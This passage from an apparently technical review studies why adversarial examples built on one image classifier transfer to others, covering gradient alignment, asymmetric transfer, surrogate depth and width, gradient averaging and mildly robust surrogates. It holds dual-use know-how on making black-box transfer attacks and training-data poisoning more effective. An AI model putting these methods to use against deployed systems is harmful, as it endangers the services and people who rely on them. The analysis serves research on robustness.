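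*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports a case where gradient alignment failed to predict transfer. Its models estimate the direction of motion in a short film. Fifty follow the wiring of the fruit fly's visual system, and six are ordinary convolutional networks, two at each of three sizes. An attack succeeded if it changed the estimated direction by more than 90 degrees.

The average cosine was 0.14 between fly models and −0.08 between convolutional networks of the same size. With a fixed budget, perturbations transferred more often between the fly models (61% against 50%), as the formula predicts. When Dhawan instead scaled each perturbation to the smallest budget that fooled its own surrogate, they transferred less often between the fly models (15% against 29%). Given the negative cosine, the formula also predicts that perturbations between the convolutional networks would lower the target's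 loss on average, yet half of them transferred at the fixed budget. However, the attack took 60 steps, and there were only three same-size pairs of convolutional networks.

### Can a symmetric quantity explain asymmetric transfer?

Earlier explanations attributed transfer to similar gradients or similar decision boundaries. Wu and colleagues objected that similarity is symmetric, yet examples from DenseNet-121 fool VGG-13 far more often than examples from VGG-13 fool DenseNet-121. Wu and Zhu repeated the objection in 2020 without citing Demontis and colleagues, whose formula already contains an answer to it.

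The objection is correct only about alignment, since the cosine doesn't depend on which model comes first. The loss increase also depends on the size of the target's gradient, which changes when the two models swap roles. In the example above, the difference in gradient size alone made the effect four times larger in one direction than in the other.

Mao and colleagues found some support for the role of gradient size. They attacked a VGG-16 face classifier with examples built on several other networks. Examples with a larger input gradient on the target tended to transfer better, regardless of how they were made. This compares examples on one target, so it doesn't show that targets with larger gradients are easier to fool. Successful examples may also have larger gradients partly because they succeeded, since the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss tends to be larger where a model is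 already wrong.

A second source of asymmetry is the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose the target's score for the correct class exceeds its score for the other class by a margin $m$, and let the loss be minus this margin. The example changes the target's answer when the loss increase exceeds the margin:

$$\varepsilon RS>m\quad\text{or equivalently}\quad\varepsilon R>\frac{m}{S}$$

The quantity $m/S$ is approximately the distance from the image to the target's decision boundary. A sensitive model with a wide margin can be harder to fool than a less sensitive model with a narrow one. If model A in the earlier example has a margin of 2 and model B has a margin of 0.2, A's loss rises more than B's (1.2 versus 0.3), but only B's answer changes.

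This also explains why gradient size is hard to compare between different kinds of model. Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten makes $S$, $m$ and the loss increase ten times larger, but doesn't change the network's answers.

Mao and colleagues have indirect evidence that distance from the decision boundary matters. They built adversarial examples from photographs that the surrogate classified correctly and from photographs that it already misclassified. The examples built from misclassified photographs transferred better to the commercial services. They suggest that these photographs are closer to the true boundary between classes. But the services may have already misclassified some of them before the attack, in which case the perturbation didn't cause the error.

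The third source of asymmetry is the norm. Under the maximum norm, FGSM follows only the signs of the surrogate's gradient. For this attack, the fraction of the white-box effect that survives transfer is

$$R_\infty(\text{surrogate}\to\text{target})=\frac{\operatorname{sign}(\hat g)\cdot g}{\|g\|_1}$$

where $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the target's gradient. Swapping the models changes the result. Take an image with two pixels and two models with gradients $(1,1)$ and $(10,-0.1)$. Their cosine is 0.70 in both directions. If the first model is the surrogate, the signs are $(1,1)$. The second model's loss then rises by $10-0.1=9.9$ per unit of budget, which is 98% of the white-box effect of 10.1. If the second model is the surrogate, the signs are $(1,-1)$ and the first model's loss rises by $1-1=0$.

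The difference comes from how each gradient is spread over the pixels. The second model depends almost entirely on one pixel, so a surrogate that gets that pixel's sign right achieves nearly the full effect. When the second model is the surrogate, it gives equal weight to a pixel that hardly matters to it, and its sign for that pixel is wrong for the first model. Two networks could therefore transfer very unequally to each other even with equal gradient sizes and margins. Wu and colleagues did not report the measurements needed to tell whether large and small networks differ in this way.

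### Two readings of the depth table

In the digit experiment with networks of different depths, attacks seem to transfer better from shallow surrogates, and the target's depth seems to hardly matter. The first-order account allows another reading, in which shallow networks align better with other networks and deep targets are more sensitive. In that case, the target's depth seems not to matter because a deeper target's lower alignment with the surrogate and higher sensitivity roughly cancel.

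The published transfer rates can't distinguish the two. The analysis that follows is a calculation from those rates, not a result that Wu and colleagues report. On the surrogate reading, each rate is a factor $u$ for the surrogate times a term $m$ for the pair, which is the same in both directions. On the target reading, it is a symmetric alignment term $r$ times a factor $v$ for the target. Any table that fits the surrogate reading also fits the target reading, because

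$$u_s\,m_{st}=\underbrace{(u_s\,u_t\,m_{st})}_{r_{st}}\times\underbrace{\frac{1}{u_t}}_{v_t}$$

where $s$ is the surrogate and $t$ the target.

The digit rates do fit this form. The linear network fools the two-layer network 1.19 times as often as the reverse, and the two-layer network fools the four-layer network 1.12 times as often as the reverse. Multiplying these ratios predicts 1.33 for the linear and four-layer networks, and the observed ratio is also 1.33. All the other combinations agree to within 3%. Comparing each network with the linear one gives these factors:

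| Hidden layers | Strength as a surrogate ($u$) | Sensitivity as a target ($v$) |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **2** | 0.84 | 1.19 |
| **4** | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| **8** | 0.48 | 2.06 |

The surrogate reading looks simpler because its pair term stays between about 57% and 64% for every pair, so the surrogate's depth explains nearly the whole table. The target reading requires larger changes that happen to offset each other. With the linear surrogate, for example, moving from the two-layer target to the eight-layer target would lower alignment by 41% and raise sensitivity by 74%.

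That balance need not be a coincidence, however. Suppose every network's gradient consists of a part $c$ that all the networks share and a private part, which is perpendicular to $c$ and to every other network's private part. Only the shared part contributes to $\hat g\cdot g$, so

$$\Delta J\approx\varepsilon\,\frac{\|c\|_2^2}{\|\hat g\|_2}$$

The target's private part cancels out because it lengthens the target's gradient and lowers the alignment by the same factor. The surrogate's private part still reduces transfer because it uses some of the perturbation budget on a direction that doesn't affect the target. If deeper networks have larger private parts, they will be worse surrogates and more sensitive to white-box attacks, but no easier to fool by transfer.

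Wu and colleagues found a similar division in real networks. They split the gradient of a ResNet-34 into its averaged direction and the remainder. A small step along either one changed the ResNet's prediction. A small step along the averaged direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large step along the remainder did not. This shows that part of a gradient can fail to transfer, but it does not show that this part is larger in deeper networks.

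Measuring the networks' gradients could settle whether the target-based explanation is right. If it is, the eight-layer digit network should be roughly twice as sensitive as the linear one, after adjusting for the scale of its scores, and its gradients should have lower cosine similarity with those of the other networks. If sensitivity is about the same at every depth, the asymmetry must come from something else, such as the signs used by the attack or the curvature of the loss.

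The factor of two is only a rough guide to transfer rates because it describes the increase in loss. Doubling that increase won't double the transfer rate if most images are far from the decision boundary, and no rate can exceed 100%. The perturbation was also large, so the linear approximation may be poor for the deeper networks.

The ImageNet rates fit the two readings less well. On either reading, the product of the transfer rates around a loop of three networks should be the same in both directions. From ResNet-18 to VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 and back to ResNet-18, the product is smaller than in the reverse direction, by 24% for the iterated attack and 30% for the one-step attack. Some of this difference may come from using transfer rates in place of loss increases. It may also mean that one number per network isn't enough to explain the asymmetry in transfer between different architectures.

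### Whether larger networks are more sensitive

The target reading depends on sensitivity rising with depth, and evidence from outside the transfer literature doesn't show that it generally does. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for common networks with random starting weights, first-order vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of input values, regardless of architecture. Any effect of size would therefore have to develop during training.

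In trained networks, extra width can increase or decrease sensitivity, depending on the starting width. Gamba, Azizpour and Björkman (2023), in *On the Lipschitz Constant of Deep Networks and Double Descent*, trained convolutional networks and ResNets of many widths on CIFAR images, with up to 20% of the labels randomly changed. The size of the loss gradient rose with width, peaked near the smallest width that could fit all the training data, and then fell. They trained the networks without weight decay or other explicit regularisation, so the fall came from the extra width and ordinary training.

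Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, give further evidence that sensitivity does not simply increase with network size. They trained 2,160 fully connected networks until each classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly. The network with the most parameters generalised best, and networks that generalised better tended to have outputs that were less sensitive to small changes in the image. This suggests that large networks of this kind tend to be less sensitive. But the networks also differed in depth, width and training settings, and Novak and colleagues measured average sensitivity, which may differ from sensitivity to changes chosen by an attacker.

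The effect of depth is less predictable. In *Robustness in deep learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022) prove that it depends on how the network is initialized and trained. In lazy training, where the weights stay close to their starting values, depth improves average robustness with one common initialization and reduces it with two others. Two experiments on depth could therefore produce different results and both be correct.

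Dhawan's convolutional networks, which estimate the direction of motion instead of classifying images, allow a direct comparison of distances to the boundary. The smallest networks, with about 8,000 parameters, were the easiest to fool. At half contrast, the median perturbation needed to reverse their estimated direction was 0.137 times the contrast, compared with 0.194 for both the networks with 50,000 parameters and those with almost a million.

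These results make it risky to assume that the deeper digit networks were more sensitive, although they don't rule it out. They are more consistent with the ImageNet results, where larger targets misclassified fewer transferred examples. Lower sensitivity would produce that pattern, but so would wider margins or weaker alignment with the surrogates.

### What the formula leaves unexplained

The formula uses both models' gradients but has no term for depth, width or parameter count, so capacity can affect transfer only by changing those gradients. Regularisation clearly links capacity to the size of the target's gradient, because penalising large weights tends to make the learned function less steep. There is no equally clear reason why a smaller surrogate's gradient should point in a direction that transfers better to other models.

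Demontis and colleagues argue that less complex surrogates learn smoother and more stable functions, which approximate the target better. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) also links smoothness to lower complexity. But Mao and colleagues argue that varying surrogate depth within one family is a better test than varying the regularisation. In their comparison, a middle depth sometimes transferred best, which would not happen if alignment improved steadily as networks got smaller.

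Demontis and colleagues' results also suggest that the effect of a surrogate's complexity on alignment depends on which gradient the attacker follows. In attacks on trained classifiers, low-complexity surrogates were better aligned on average. But when they added harmful examples to the training data in separate experiments, the best surrogates were generally those whose complexity matched the target's, and these also tended to be better aligned.

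Accuracy alone doesn't explain why accurate shallow networks often transfer better than accurate deep ones. Wu and colleagues argue that accurate networks should have similar decision boundaries because they all approximate the same true one. This helps explain why poorly trained surrogates transfer badly, but by itself it would favour larger surrogates, which are usually more accurate. If the shallow networks' gradients are in fact better aligned with the target's, added depth must somehow make a network's gradient less like those of other networks, even as its predictions become more like theirs.

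## Large surrogates and overfitted perturbations

Added depth might turn a network's gradient away from those of other networks through a kind of overfitting. On this account, a complex surrogate's loss surface has many small bumps as well as broad slopes, and the gradient that an attack follows mixes the two. The target has similar slopes because it has learned the same task, but its bumps are in different places. Much of the perturbation therefore raises the surrogate's loss by following bumps that the target doesn't share, and the target still classifies the image correctly. The perturbation has overfitted the surrogate, as a model can overfit its training data.

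Demontis and colleagues illustrate this with drawings of the loss along a single feature. On the complex surrogate, the attack ends on a small local peak. That point fails even against a classifier of the same type trained on different data, because that classifier's peak is in a different place. On the simple surrogate, the attack ends at a point that fools both simple and complex targets.

This result could occur because the surrogate's loss depends heavily on which images it was trained on, or because the loss changes erratically between slightly different inputs. A model can have either property without the other, and researchers have measured them separately.

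### Loss variance

Demontis and colleagues measured how much the surrogate's loss depends on its training data. If $\hat J(x,y)$ is the loss of a surrogate trained on a random sample $\mathcal D$, the loss variance at the point $(x,y)$ is

$$V(x,y)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat J(x,y)^2\big]-\big(\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal D}\big[\hat J(x,y)\big]\big)^2$$

Suppose we train two kinds of surrogate on the same three sampled training sets and measure each model's loss on one image. The first kind has losses of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the second has losses of 0.2, 1.0 and 1.8. The average loss is 1.0 for both, but the variance is 0.007 for the first and 0.43 for the second.

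Demontis and colleagues estimated the loss variance of each of their digit classifiers using ten training sets. As with gradient size, they compared it only between versions of the same type of classifier. The less complex versions had lower variance, and their attacks transferred better.

Demontis and colleagues found that the smallest change needed to make a support vector machine surrogate misclassify a digit was visibly larger when the surrogate was strongly regularised, and so less complex, than when it was weakly regularised. They attribute this to the irregular loss of the more complex models, which has local peaks closer to the original image.

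Local peaks can't explain all of these results, however, because three of the five types of surrogate were linear. A linear model's score changes at the same rate everywhere, so its loss has no local peaks where an attack could get stuck. Yet weakly regularised linear surrogates also transferred worse. Their gradients point along their weight vectors, which depend more on the particular training images when regularisation is weak. This dependence must be why they transferred worse.

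Loss variance is also an imperfect measure of that dependence. The loss in these experiments is the classifier's score with its sign set by the true label, so halving all the scores would reduce the variance to a quarter without changing the direction of any attack. Regularisation shrinks the weights, which probably lowers the variance partly in this way. The attack also uses only the gradient of the loss, so if retraining just added a constant to the loss everywhere, the variance could be large while the gradients stayed identical.

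### Noisy gradients

Wu and colleagues argue that even in an accurate network, the gradient fluctuates strongly between nearby images, a phenomenon known as shattered gradients. Two accurate networks should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, but the surrogate's local fluctuations tilt its gradient away from the direction the two networks share.

Their remedy is the averaging over noisy copies of the image described earlier:

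$$G_\sigma(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[\nabla_x J(x+\xi,y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x J(x+\xi_i,y)$$

Here each $\xi_i$ is a random perturbation with standard deviation $\sigma$ per pixel, and $m$ is the number of copies.

Averaging helped iterated attacks on ImageNet as well as one-step attacks. With a budget of 15 brightness levels, the transfer rate from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-152 rose from 50.1% to 80.6%. The plain attack took 100 steps of one brightness level, and the averaged attack took five steps of five levels with 20 noisy copies each, so both computed 100 gradients per image. The difference in step size seems to matter little. From DenseNet-121 to VGG-13, plain attacks succeeded 58.7% of the time with five large steps and 62.2% with 100 small ones, compared with 82.2% for the averaged attack.

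If larger surrogates transfer worse because their gradients are noisier, averaging should help them more. Wu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their published rates allow it for two ResNets of different depths. Each cell gives the transfer rate without and with averaging:

| Surrogate | DenseNet-121 target | VGG-13 target | VGG-19 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet-34** | 51.5% → 76.4% | 53.8% → 74.8% | 49.1% → 74.5% |
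| **ResNet-152** | 52.5% → 81.3% | 47.7% → 71.1% | 42.9% → 72.6% |

The deeper surrogate gained more from averaging against every target. Against VGG-19, ResNet-34's lead shrank from 6.2 percentage points to 1.9. As a surrogate, VGG-19 also gained four to six points more than VGG-13 against all three targets from other families. This is some of the best evidence that noisy gradients contribute to the disadvantage of deep surrogates. But averaging also raised the smaller surrogates' rates by about 20 to 30 points, so most of the noise isn't specific to large networks. And VGG-19 was the better of the two VGG surrogates even without averaging, which the noisy-gradient argument gives no reason to expect.

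Noise explains much less of the difference between architectures. Adversarial examples made on DenseNet-121 fooled VGG-13 62.2% of the time, while those made on VGG-13 fooled DenseNet-121 24.1% of the time. Averaging raised these rates to 82.2% and 49.2%, which narrowed the gap from 38 points to 33.

Averaging barely improved transfer from LeNet, the small, inaccurate CIFAR-10 network. With the iterated attack, LeNet's transfer rate rose from 30.8% to 31.7% against ResNet-20 and from 30.6% to 31.3% against the DenseNet. Under the same conditions, the rate from ResNet-20 to the DenseNet rose from 85.9% to 97.6%. Wu and colleagues suggest that LeNet had not learned the data well enough, so its decision boundary differed from those of the accurate networks on a large scale, which removing small fluctuations can't correct.

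### A toy model of averaging

A simple model shows why averaging can help one surrogate a lot and another hardly at all. Take the earlier split of a gradient into a shared part $c$ and a private part, and divide the surrogate's private part in two: a stable part $s$ specific to this surrogate, and noise $n$ that changes from one nearby input to the next. All three parts are perpendicular. Averaging over $m$ independent samples leaves $c$ and $s$ unchanged but divides the typical length of the noise by $\sqrt m$. The alignment with the shared direction is then approximately

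$$R_m=\frac{\|c\|}{\sqrt{\|c\|^2+\|s\|^2+\|n\|^2/m}}$$

Suppose the shared and specific parts each have length 1 and the noise has length 2. One sample gives an alignment of $1/\sqrt6=0.41$. Averaging 20 samples shrinks the noise to about 0.45 and raises the alignment to 0.67. Further averaging can't raise it above $1/\sqrt2=0.71$, because the specific part remains.

The second column of results below is for a surrogate that has learned the task poorly. It has less noise (length 1) but a larger specific part (length 3). The lengths are invented for illustration.

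| Samples averaged | Accurate surrogate | Poorly trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| **5** | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| **20** | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| **No limit** | 0.71 | 0.32 |

The poorly trained surrogate behaves like LeNet. It has the less noisy gradient of the two, but it starts out less well aligned and gains almost nothing.

The alignment with a target would be lower than these figures because the target's gradient also has a part specific to that model. Gradients at nearby inputs also aren't fully independent. If the added noise is too weak, the gradients of all the copies fluctuate in nearly the same way, and if it is too strong, they no longer reflect the slope near the original image well. Wu and colleagues found the best transfer at an intermediate noise level, about 15 brightness levels for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161.

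The model also separates noisy gradients from dependence on the training data. A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so it has no noise to average away, but it can still have a large specific part. Using several independently trained surrogates would shrink that part. With three such surrogates, the alignment in the example rises from 0.41 to 0.61, and with 20 samples for each it reaches 0.85. When Wu and colleagues combined ResNet-18, ResNet-34 and ResNet-101, averaging still increased how often the correct label dropped out of DenseNet-121's top five guesses, from 43.0% to 75.5%. Combining three networks had therefore not removed most of the noise, although three ResNets are probably too similar for their specific parts to be independent.

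### Why the simplest surrogate isn't the best

This argument implies that surrogates of intermediate complexity transfer best, though it is often shortened to "smaller surrogates transfer better". A surrogate that is too simple can't learn the task, so its gradient has little in common with the target's, while one that is too complex learns the task but adds detail of its own. Miller and Vosoughi state in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates* that the surrogate should generalise well enough to approximate the target's decision boundary, and that its own boundary should be simple enough to have few local peaks nearby.

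The best surrogate complexity should therefore depend on the task. A linear classifier can recognise most handwritten digits, and it was the best surrogate in the digit experiments with networks of different depths. On CIFAR-10, even LeNet was too weak. The cases where Mao and colleagues found that a middle depth transferred best also fit this prediction.

The prediction is hard to refute because, whichever depth turns out to be best, one can say that the shallower networks underfitted and the deeper ones had too much detail. A test would need to measure underfitting and excess detail in advance, for example by recording each surrogate's accuracy and how much its gradients change with retraining, and then predict which surrogate will transfer best.

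### The exception in poisoning attacks

Poisoning attacks, which add harmful examples to the target's training data, are the exception already mentioned. They generally worked best when the surrogate matched the target's complexity. Demontis and colleagues used digit classifiers trained on 500 images and added up to 125 harmful ones. Simple logistic and ridge surrogates still did better against linear targets, but for support vector machines, surrogates with higher loss variance transferred better.

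Their explanation is that a poisoning attack maximises the target's error on clean images after training, and for most classifiers this error varies little between training samples. With little variance to reduce, a simple surrogate loses its advantage and gradient alignment matters more. The effect of a harmful training example depends on how the model responds to it during training, and regularisation controls that response, so it makes sense that a surrogate with regularisation similar to the target's would be better aligned.

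This limits but doesn't contradict the overfitting argument, which applies only where the surrogate's loss is unstable. But low variance alone would only make complexity irrelevant, so it doesn't explain why the complex surrogate did better with the support vector machines. In a second experiment, on face recognition with 300 training images, simple and complex surrogates did not differ significantly.

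Some of the poisoning results support the idea that attacks get stuck on local peaks. In several cases, examples built on a surrogate did more damage than examples built with the target's own gradients. That can't happen under the first-order formula, where the white-box attack is always the strongest. Demontis and colleagues suggest that the surrogate's smoother loss led the attack to a higher peak than it would have found on the target.

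### Does size make the loss surface rougher?

The argument explains the effect of size only if larger networks have rougher or less stable loss surfaces. Demontis and colleagues mostly varied regularisation rather than network size.

Miller and Vosoughi measured the curvature of the loss for five CIFAR-10 surrogates by estimating how quickly the gradient changes over a small step. ResNet-18 had the lowest curvature throughout training and was also the best surrogate. But it wasn't the smallest, since its usual CIFAR-10 version has about 11 million parameters, compared with roughly 2 million for MobileNetV2, 6 million for GoogLeNet and 7 million for DenseNet-121. Low curvature therefore doesn't require few parameters, though it may go with shallow depth, since ResNet-18 has far fewer layers than DenseNet-121.

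They also compared the plain iterated attack with one that uses momentum, which carries over part of the direction from previous steps and helps the attack get past local peaks. The advantage of momentum rose and fell with each surrogate's curvature during training, with an average correlation of 0.86. This supports the claim that attacks get stuck on rough surfaces. In a regression, curvature and gradient similarity both predicted transfer. However, the regression included a separate constant for each surrogate, which absorbs fixed differences between the five networks. It therefore shows that a network transfers differently as its curvature changes during training, but not that larger networks have higher curvature.

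Studies that vary only the width of a network find that extra width eventually makes the loss smoother. Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, trained convolutional networks of 64 widths on CIFAR images. Like the gradient size discussed earlier, the curvature of the loss peaked near the interpolation threshold, the smallest width at which a network fits all its training data, and then fell rapidly. The pattern appeared on CIFAR-100 without artificial label errors, and in ResNets trained with common techniques such as data augmentation.

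These measurements don't quite match what an attack encounters. They average over mild changes to training images, and those changes are unlikely to follow adversarial directions. Also, when a network assigns almost all the probability to the correct label, its cross-entropy loss is nearly flat even if its scores change steeply. Wide networks may therefore appear smooth partly because they are confident. The gradient's length doesn't affect an attack that uses only its direction.

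Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, avoided the second problem by measuring the network's outputs instead of its loss. They estimated the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output can change with the input, from the network's steepest slope on the training data. This estimate also rose with width up to the interpolation threshold and then fell, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers. In a separate experiment on a small synthetic dataset, it grew 63-fold during training in a network 256 units wide and 40-fold in one 65,536 units wide. These results give no sign that very wide networks become more irregular, but they are weaker evidence about bumps than a measurement of curvature would be, because a steep function can still be smooth.

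Evidence from decision boundaries supports the same conclusion. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) mapped the classes that networks assign to images in the plane through three CIFAR-10 photographs. When 20% of the training labels were wrong, ResNets near the interpolation threshold divided the plane into many small fragments that changed when the network was retrained. Much narrower and much wider networks had simpler regions that changed less. The threshold was at about 10 filters in the first layers, while a standard ResNet-18 has 64. With correct labels, the boundaries hardly changed beyond a width of four.

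Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the curvature of the decision boundary in the full input space. Curvature was similar across the architectures and accuracies they tried, but adversarial training made the boundary considerably flatter. The training method clearly mattered more, though their main comparison can't rule out an effect of model size because it used only two ResNet designs on CIFAR-10.

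Most networks used as surrogates on CIFAR-10 are probably well past the interpolation threshold, where extra width makes the function smoother. ImageNet classifiers often misclassify some of their training images, so they may still be below the threshold, where extra width makes the function less smooth. The effect of width could then differ between the two datasets.

### Depth and width may have opposite effects

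In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) came closest to directly testing whether larger models depend more on their training data. To estimate variance, they split the CIFAR-10 training images into two halves, trained a ResNet-34 on each half and measured how much the two networks' predictions differed, repeating this for three random splits. Variance rose and then fell as they widened the network. They found the same pattern with other architectures, datasets and losses. Deeper networks had lower bias, meaning less systematic error, but higher variance.

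Other evidence on width is mostly consistent with this. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) reports that the variance of fully connected digit classifiers fell as they became wider, without first rising. Somepalli and colleagues found that decision regions changed least between training runs in the widest network they tested, a WideResNet.

There is less evidence about depth. *Synthesizing Irreproducibility in Deep Networks* (2021) describes pairs of networks that started with identical weights but were trained on synthetic data in different orders. Each pair's predictions differed more when the networks were deeper and had more units. The experiment changed depth and the number of units together, so it doesn't show which was responsible.

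If variance makes a surrogate transfer badly, extra layers should hurt transfer and extra width should eventually help. The transfer experiments fit that pattern better than they fit a rule based on parameter count. Shallower digit classifiers were better surrogates than deeper ones of the same width, and the wider of two ordinarily trained ResNets in Mądry and colleagues' experiments was the better surrogate. This support is indirect, because Yang and colleagues measured the variance of predictions, not gradients, and didn't test transfer. The comparison of ResNet widths also includes only two sizes.

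## Changing a surrogate's training without changing its size

Retraining a network changes the function it computes but not its number of parameters. Capacity alone doesn't determine how well a surrogate transfers, because the training method matters a great deal even among networks that have learned the task. In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in a dozen ways. Depending on the training, its adversarial examples fooled a VGG-16 between 15.7% and 96.6% of the time under the same perturbation budget, a wider range than in any of the experiments on depth or width.

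### Mildly robust surrogates

In *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) compared ResNet-50 surrogates that differed only in their training budget, the maximum Euclidean length of the perturbations used in adversarial training. They ran targeted attacks, which succeed only if the target gives a particular wrong answer chosen in advance, and this is much harder than causing any mistake at all. The table shows success rates for training budgets of 0 (ordinary training), 0.1 and 1. ViT is a vision transformer, and CLIP is a transformer trained to match pictures with captions.

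| Training budget | VGG-16 | DenseNet-121 | EfficientNet-B4 | ViT | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 40.0% | 77.9% | 39.6% | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| **0.1** | 78.8% | 84.0% | 68.9% | 33.4% | 11.2% |
| **1** | 62.4% | 67.0% | 53.6% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

Training the surrogate against perturbations with a Euclidean length of at most 0.1 nearly doubled the attack's success rate against VGG-16 and raised it more than eightfold against ViT. These perturbations were tiny compared with the attack's, which could change each pixel by up to 16 brightness levels, allowing a Euclidean length of about 24 on a standard ImageNet picture.

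The best amount of robustness depends on the target and the attack. The transformers in the table were easier to fool with examples made on the more robust surrogate. The attack in the table directly raises the score of the chosen class. When Springer and colleagues attacked with cross-entropy loss instead, a surrogate trained with a budget of 1 worked better than one trained with a budget of 0.1 against six of the eight convolutional targets.

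Springer and colleagues also tested whether the surrogate and target respond to similar patterns. They altered one image until the surrogate's last hidden layer responded to it much as it did to a second, unrelated image, then measured whether the last hidden layer of the target, VGG-16, did the same. Over 9,900 pairs of images, the average cosine between VGG-16's responses to the altered image and the second image was 0.33 with the ordinary surrogate, 0.53 with a training budget of 0.1, and 0.33 again with a budget of 5. The researchers suggest that mildly robust networks use features that many other networks share, while very robust ones don't use some features that ordinary networks rely on.

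### Smoothness and alignment pull in opposite directions

Zhang and colleagues explain the same rise and fall through the surrogate's gradients. They define smoothness by the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its largest eigenvalue measures how fast the input gradient changes in the direction where it changes fastest. They average this over the data:

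$$\sigma=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\lambda_{\max}\big(\nabla_x^2J(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

A smaller $\sigma$ means a smoother model. Their second quantity, gradient similarity, is the cosine called gradient alignment above.

Adversarial training makes a model smoother. Suppose an image sits at a local minimum of the loss, so that the gradient there is zero. The largest increase in loss within a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ is then approximately

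$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}J(x+\delta,y)-J(x,y)\approx\tfrac12\,\lambda_{\max}\,\varepsilon^2$$

Adversarial training penalises this increase and so penalises the curvature, more heavily for a larger budget.

Adversarial training makes a surrogate smoother, but it also lowers the surrogate's alignment with ordinary targets. Zhang and colleagues adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 on ImageNette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, using many perturbation budgets and three random seeds for each. As the budget grew, curvature fell steeply and then levelled off, while alignment fell gradually throughout. Transfer improved at small budgets, where curvature fell most, and worsened at large ones, where alignment kept falling but curvature changed little.

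They attribute the loss of alignment to a change in the training data. A perturbed image may not look like anything in the natural data, so a surrogate trained on such images learns a somewhat different task from its target. They tested this with four common ways of altering training data: blending images, pasting part of one image into another, masking regions, and softening the labels. All four lowered alignment on CIFAR-10. Masking lowered it least, and on ImageNette it made almost no difference. These results fit the explanation but don't show that unnatural images cause the loss of alignment in adversarial training.

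Softening the labels made the surrogates smoother on both datasets, but at the strongest setting it reduced the transfer rate between ResNet-18 and VGG-16, with ResNet-18 as the surrogate, from 71.4% to 46.8%. A smoother surrogate can therefore transfer worse if its gradients are poorly aligned with the target's. Better generalisation didn't help either, as the strong alterations that left the smallest gap between training and test accuracy gave the worst transfer.

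The balance between smoothness and alignment also depends on the attack budget. Against a ResNet-50 target on CIFAR-10, as the budget rose from 4 to 16 brightness levels, the correlation between transfer and alignment fell from 0.91 to 0.76, while the correlation between transfer and smoothness rose from 0.54 to 0.75. This makes sense because the gradient at the original image is a good approximation over a short step, but how quickly the gradient changes matters more over a longer one. Clean accuracy had little correlation with transfer at any budget. In a regression, smoothness and alignment together accounted for 77% to 92% of the variation in transfer on CIFAR-10 and 69% to 85% on ImageNette. Each dataset had only one surrogate architecture, so these figures describe the effects of training rather than size.

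### Separating the two effects

Adversarial training changes smoothness and alignment together, but other methods change them in different proportions. Zhang and colleagues tried two methods that penalise large input gradients, one for gradients of the loss and the other for gradients of the class scores. They also tried sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which at each training step moves the weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, then updates the original weights with the gradient computed at that point. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

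The table compares these methods on ResNet-18. Alignment and transfer are both measured against an ordinarily trained VGG-16, with an attack budget of 8 brightness levels.

| Surrogate's training | Alignment | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary** | 0.141 | 71.4% |
| **Loss-gradient penalty** | 0.139 | 93.2% |
| **Score-gradient penalty** | 0.185 | 91.3% |
| **SAM** | 0.196 | 94.1% |
| **SAM and score-gradient penalty** | 0.219 | 96.6% |

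The loss-gradient penalty left alignment almost unchanged but raised transfer by about 22 points, which is good evidence that smoothness matters independently of alignment. SAM produced less smooth surrogates than either gradient penalty but gave slightly better transfer than both, apparently because it improved alignment. Combining SAM with the score-gradient penalty gave the best alignment and the best transfer.

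These results qualify the rule from Demontis and colleagues that less complex surrogates transfer better. Zhang and colleagues argue that a smoother loss is less complex in that sense because it has fewer and wider local peaks. But the smoothest surrogates didn't always transfer best. SAM usually beat both gradient penalties on CIFAR-10 in untargeted attacks, and usually lost to both on ImageNette. Which property helps transfer more seems to depend on the data.

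### What the bounds guarantee

Zhang and colleagues also prove a lower bound on transfer, adapted from *TRS* (2021), a paper on training groups of models that are hard to fool all at once. They compare how far the perturbation $\delta$ moves along each model's gradient. $R$ is the alignment between the two gradients at the original image.

If the example fools the surrogate, $\delta$ must have moved at least some distance $c_s$ along the surrogate's gradient. If it moves further than some distance $c_t$ along the target's gradient, it fools the target as well. The distances moved along the two gradients can differ by at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R}$. An example that fools the surrogate is therefore certain to fool the target when

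$$c_s-\varepsilon\sqrt{2-2R}>c_t$$

The two distances depend on curvature:

$$c_s=\min_x\frac{J_s'(x+\delta)-J_s(x,y)-\bar\sigma_s\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_xJ_s(x,y)\|_2},\qquad c_t=\max_x\frac{J_t'(x+\delta)-J_t(x,y)+\bar\sigma_t\varepsilon^2/2}{\|\nabla_xJ_t(x,y)\|_2}$$

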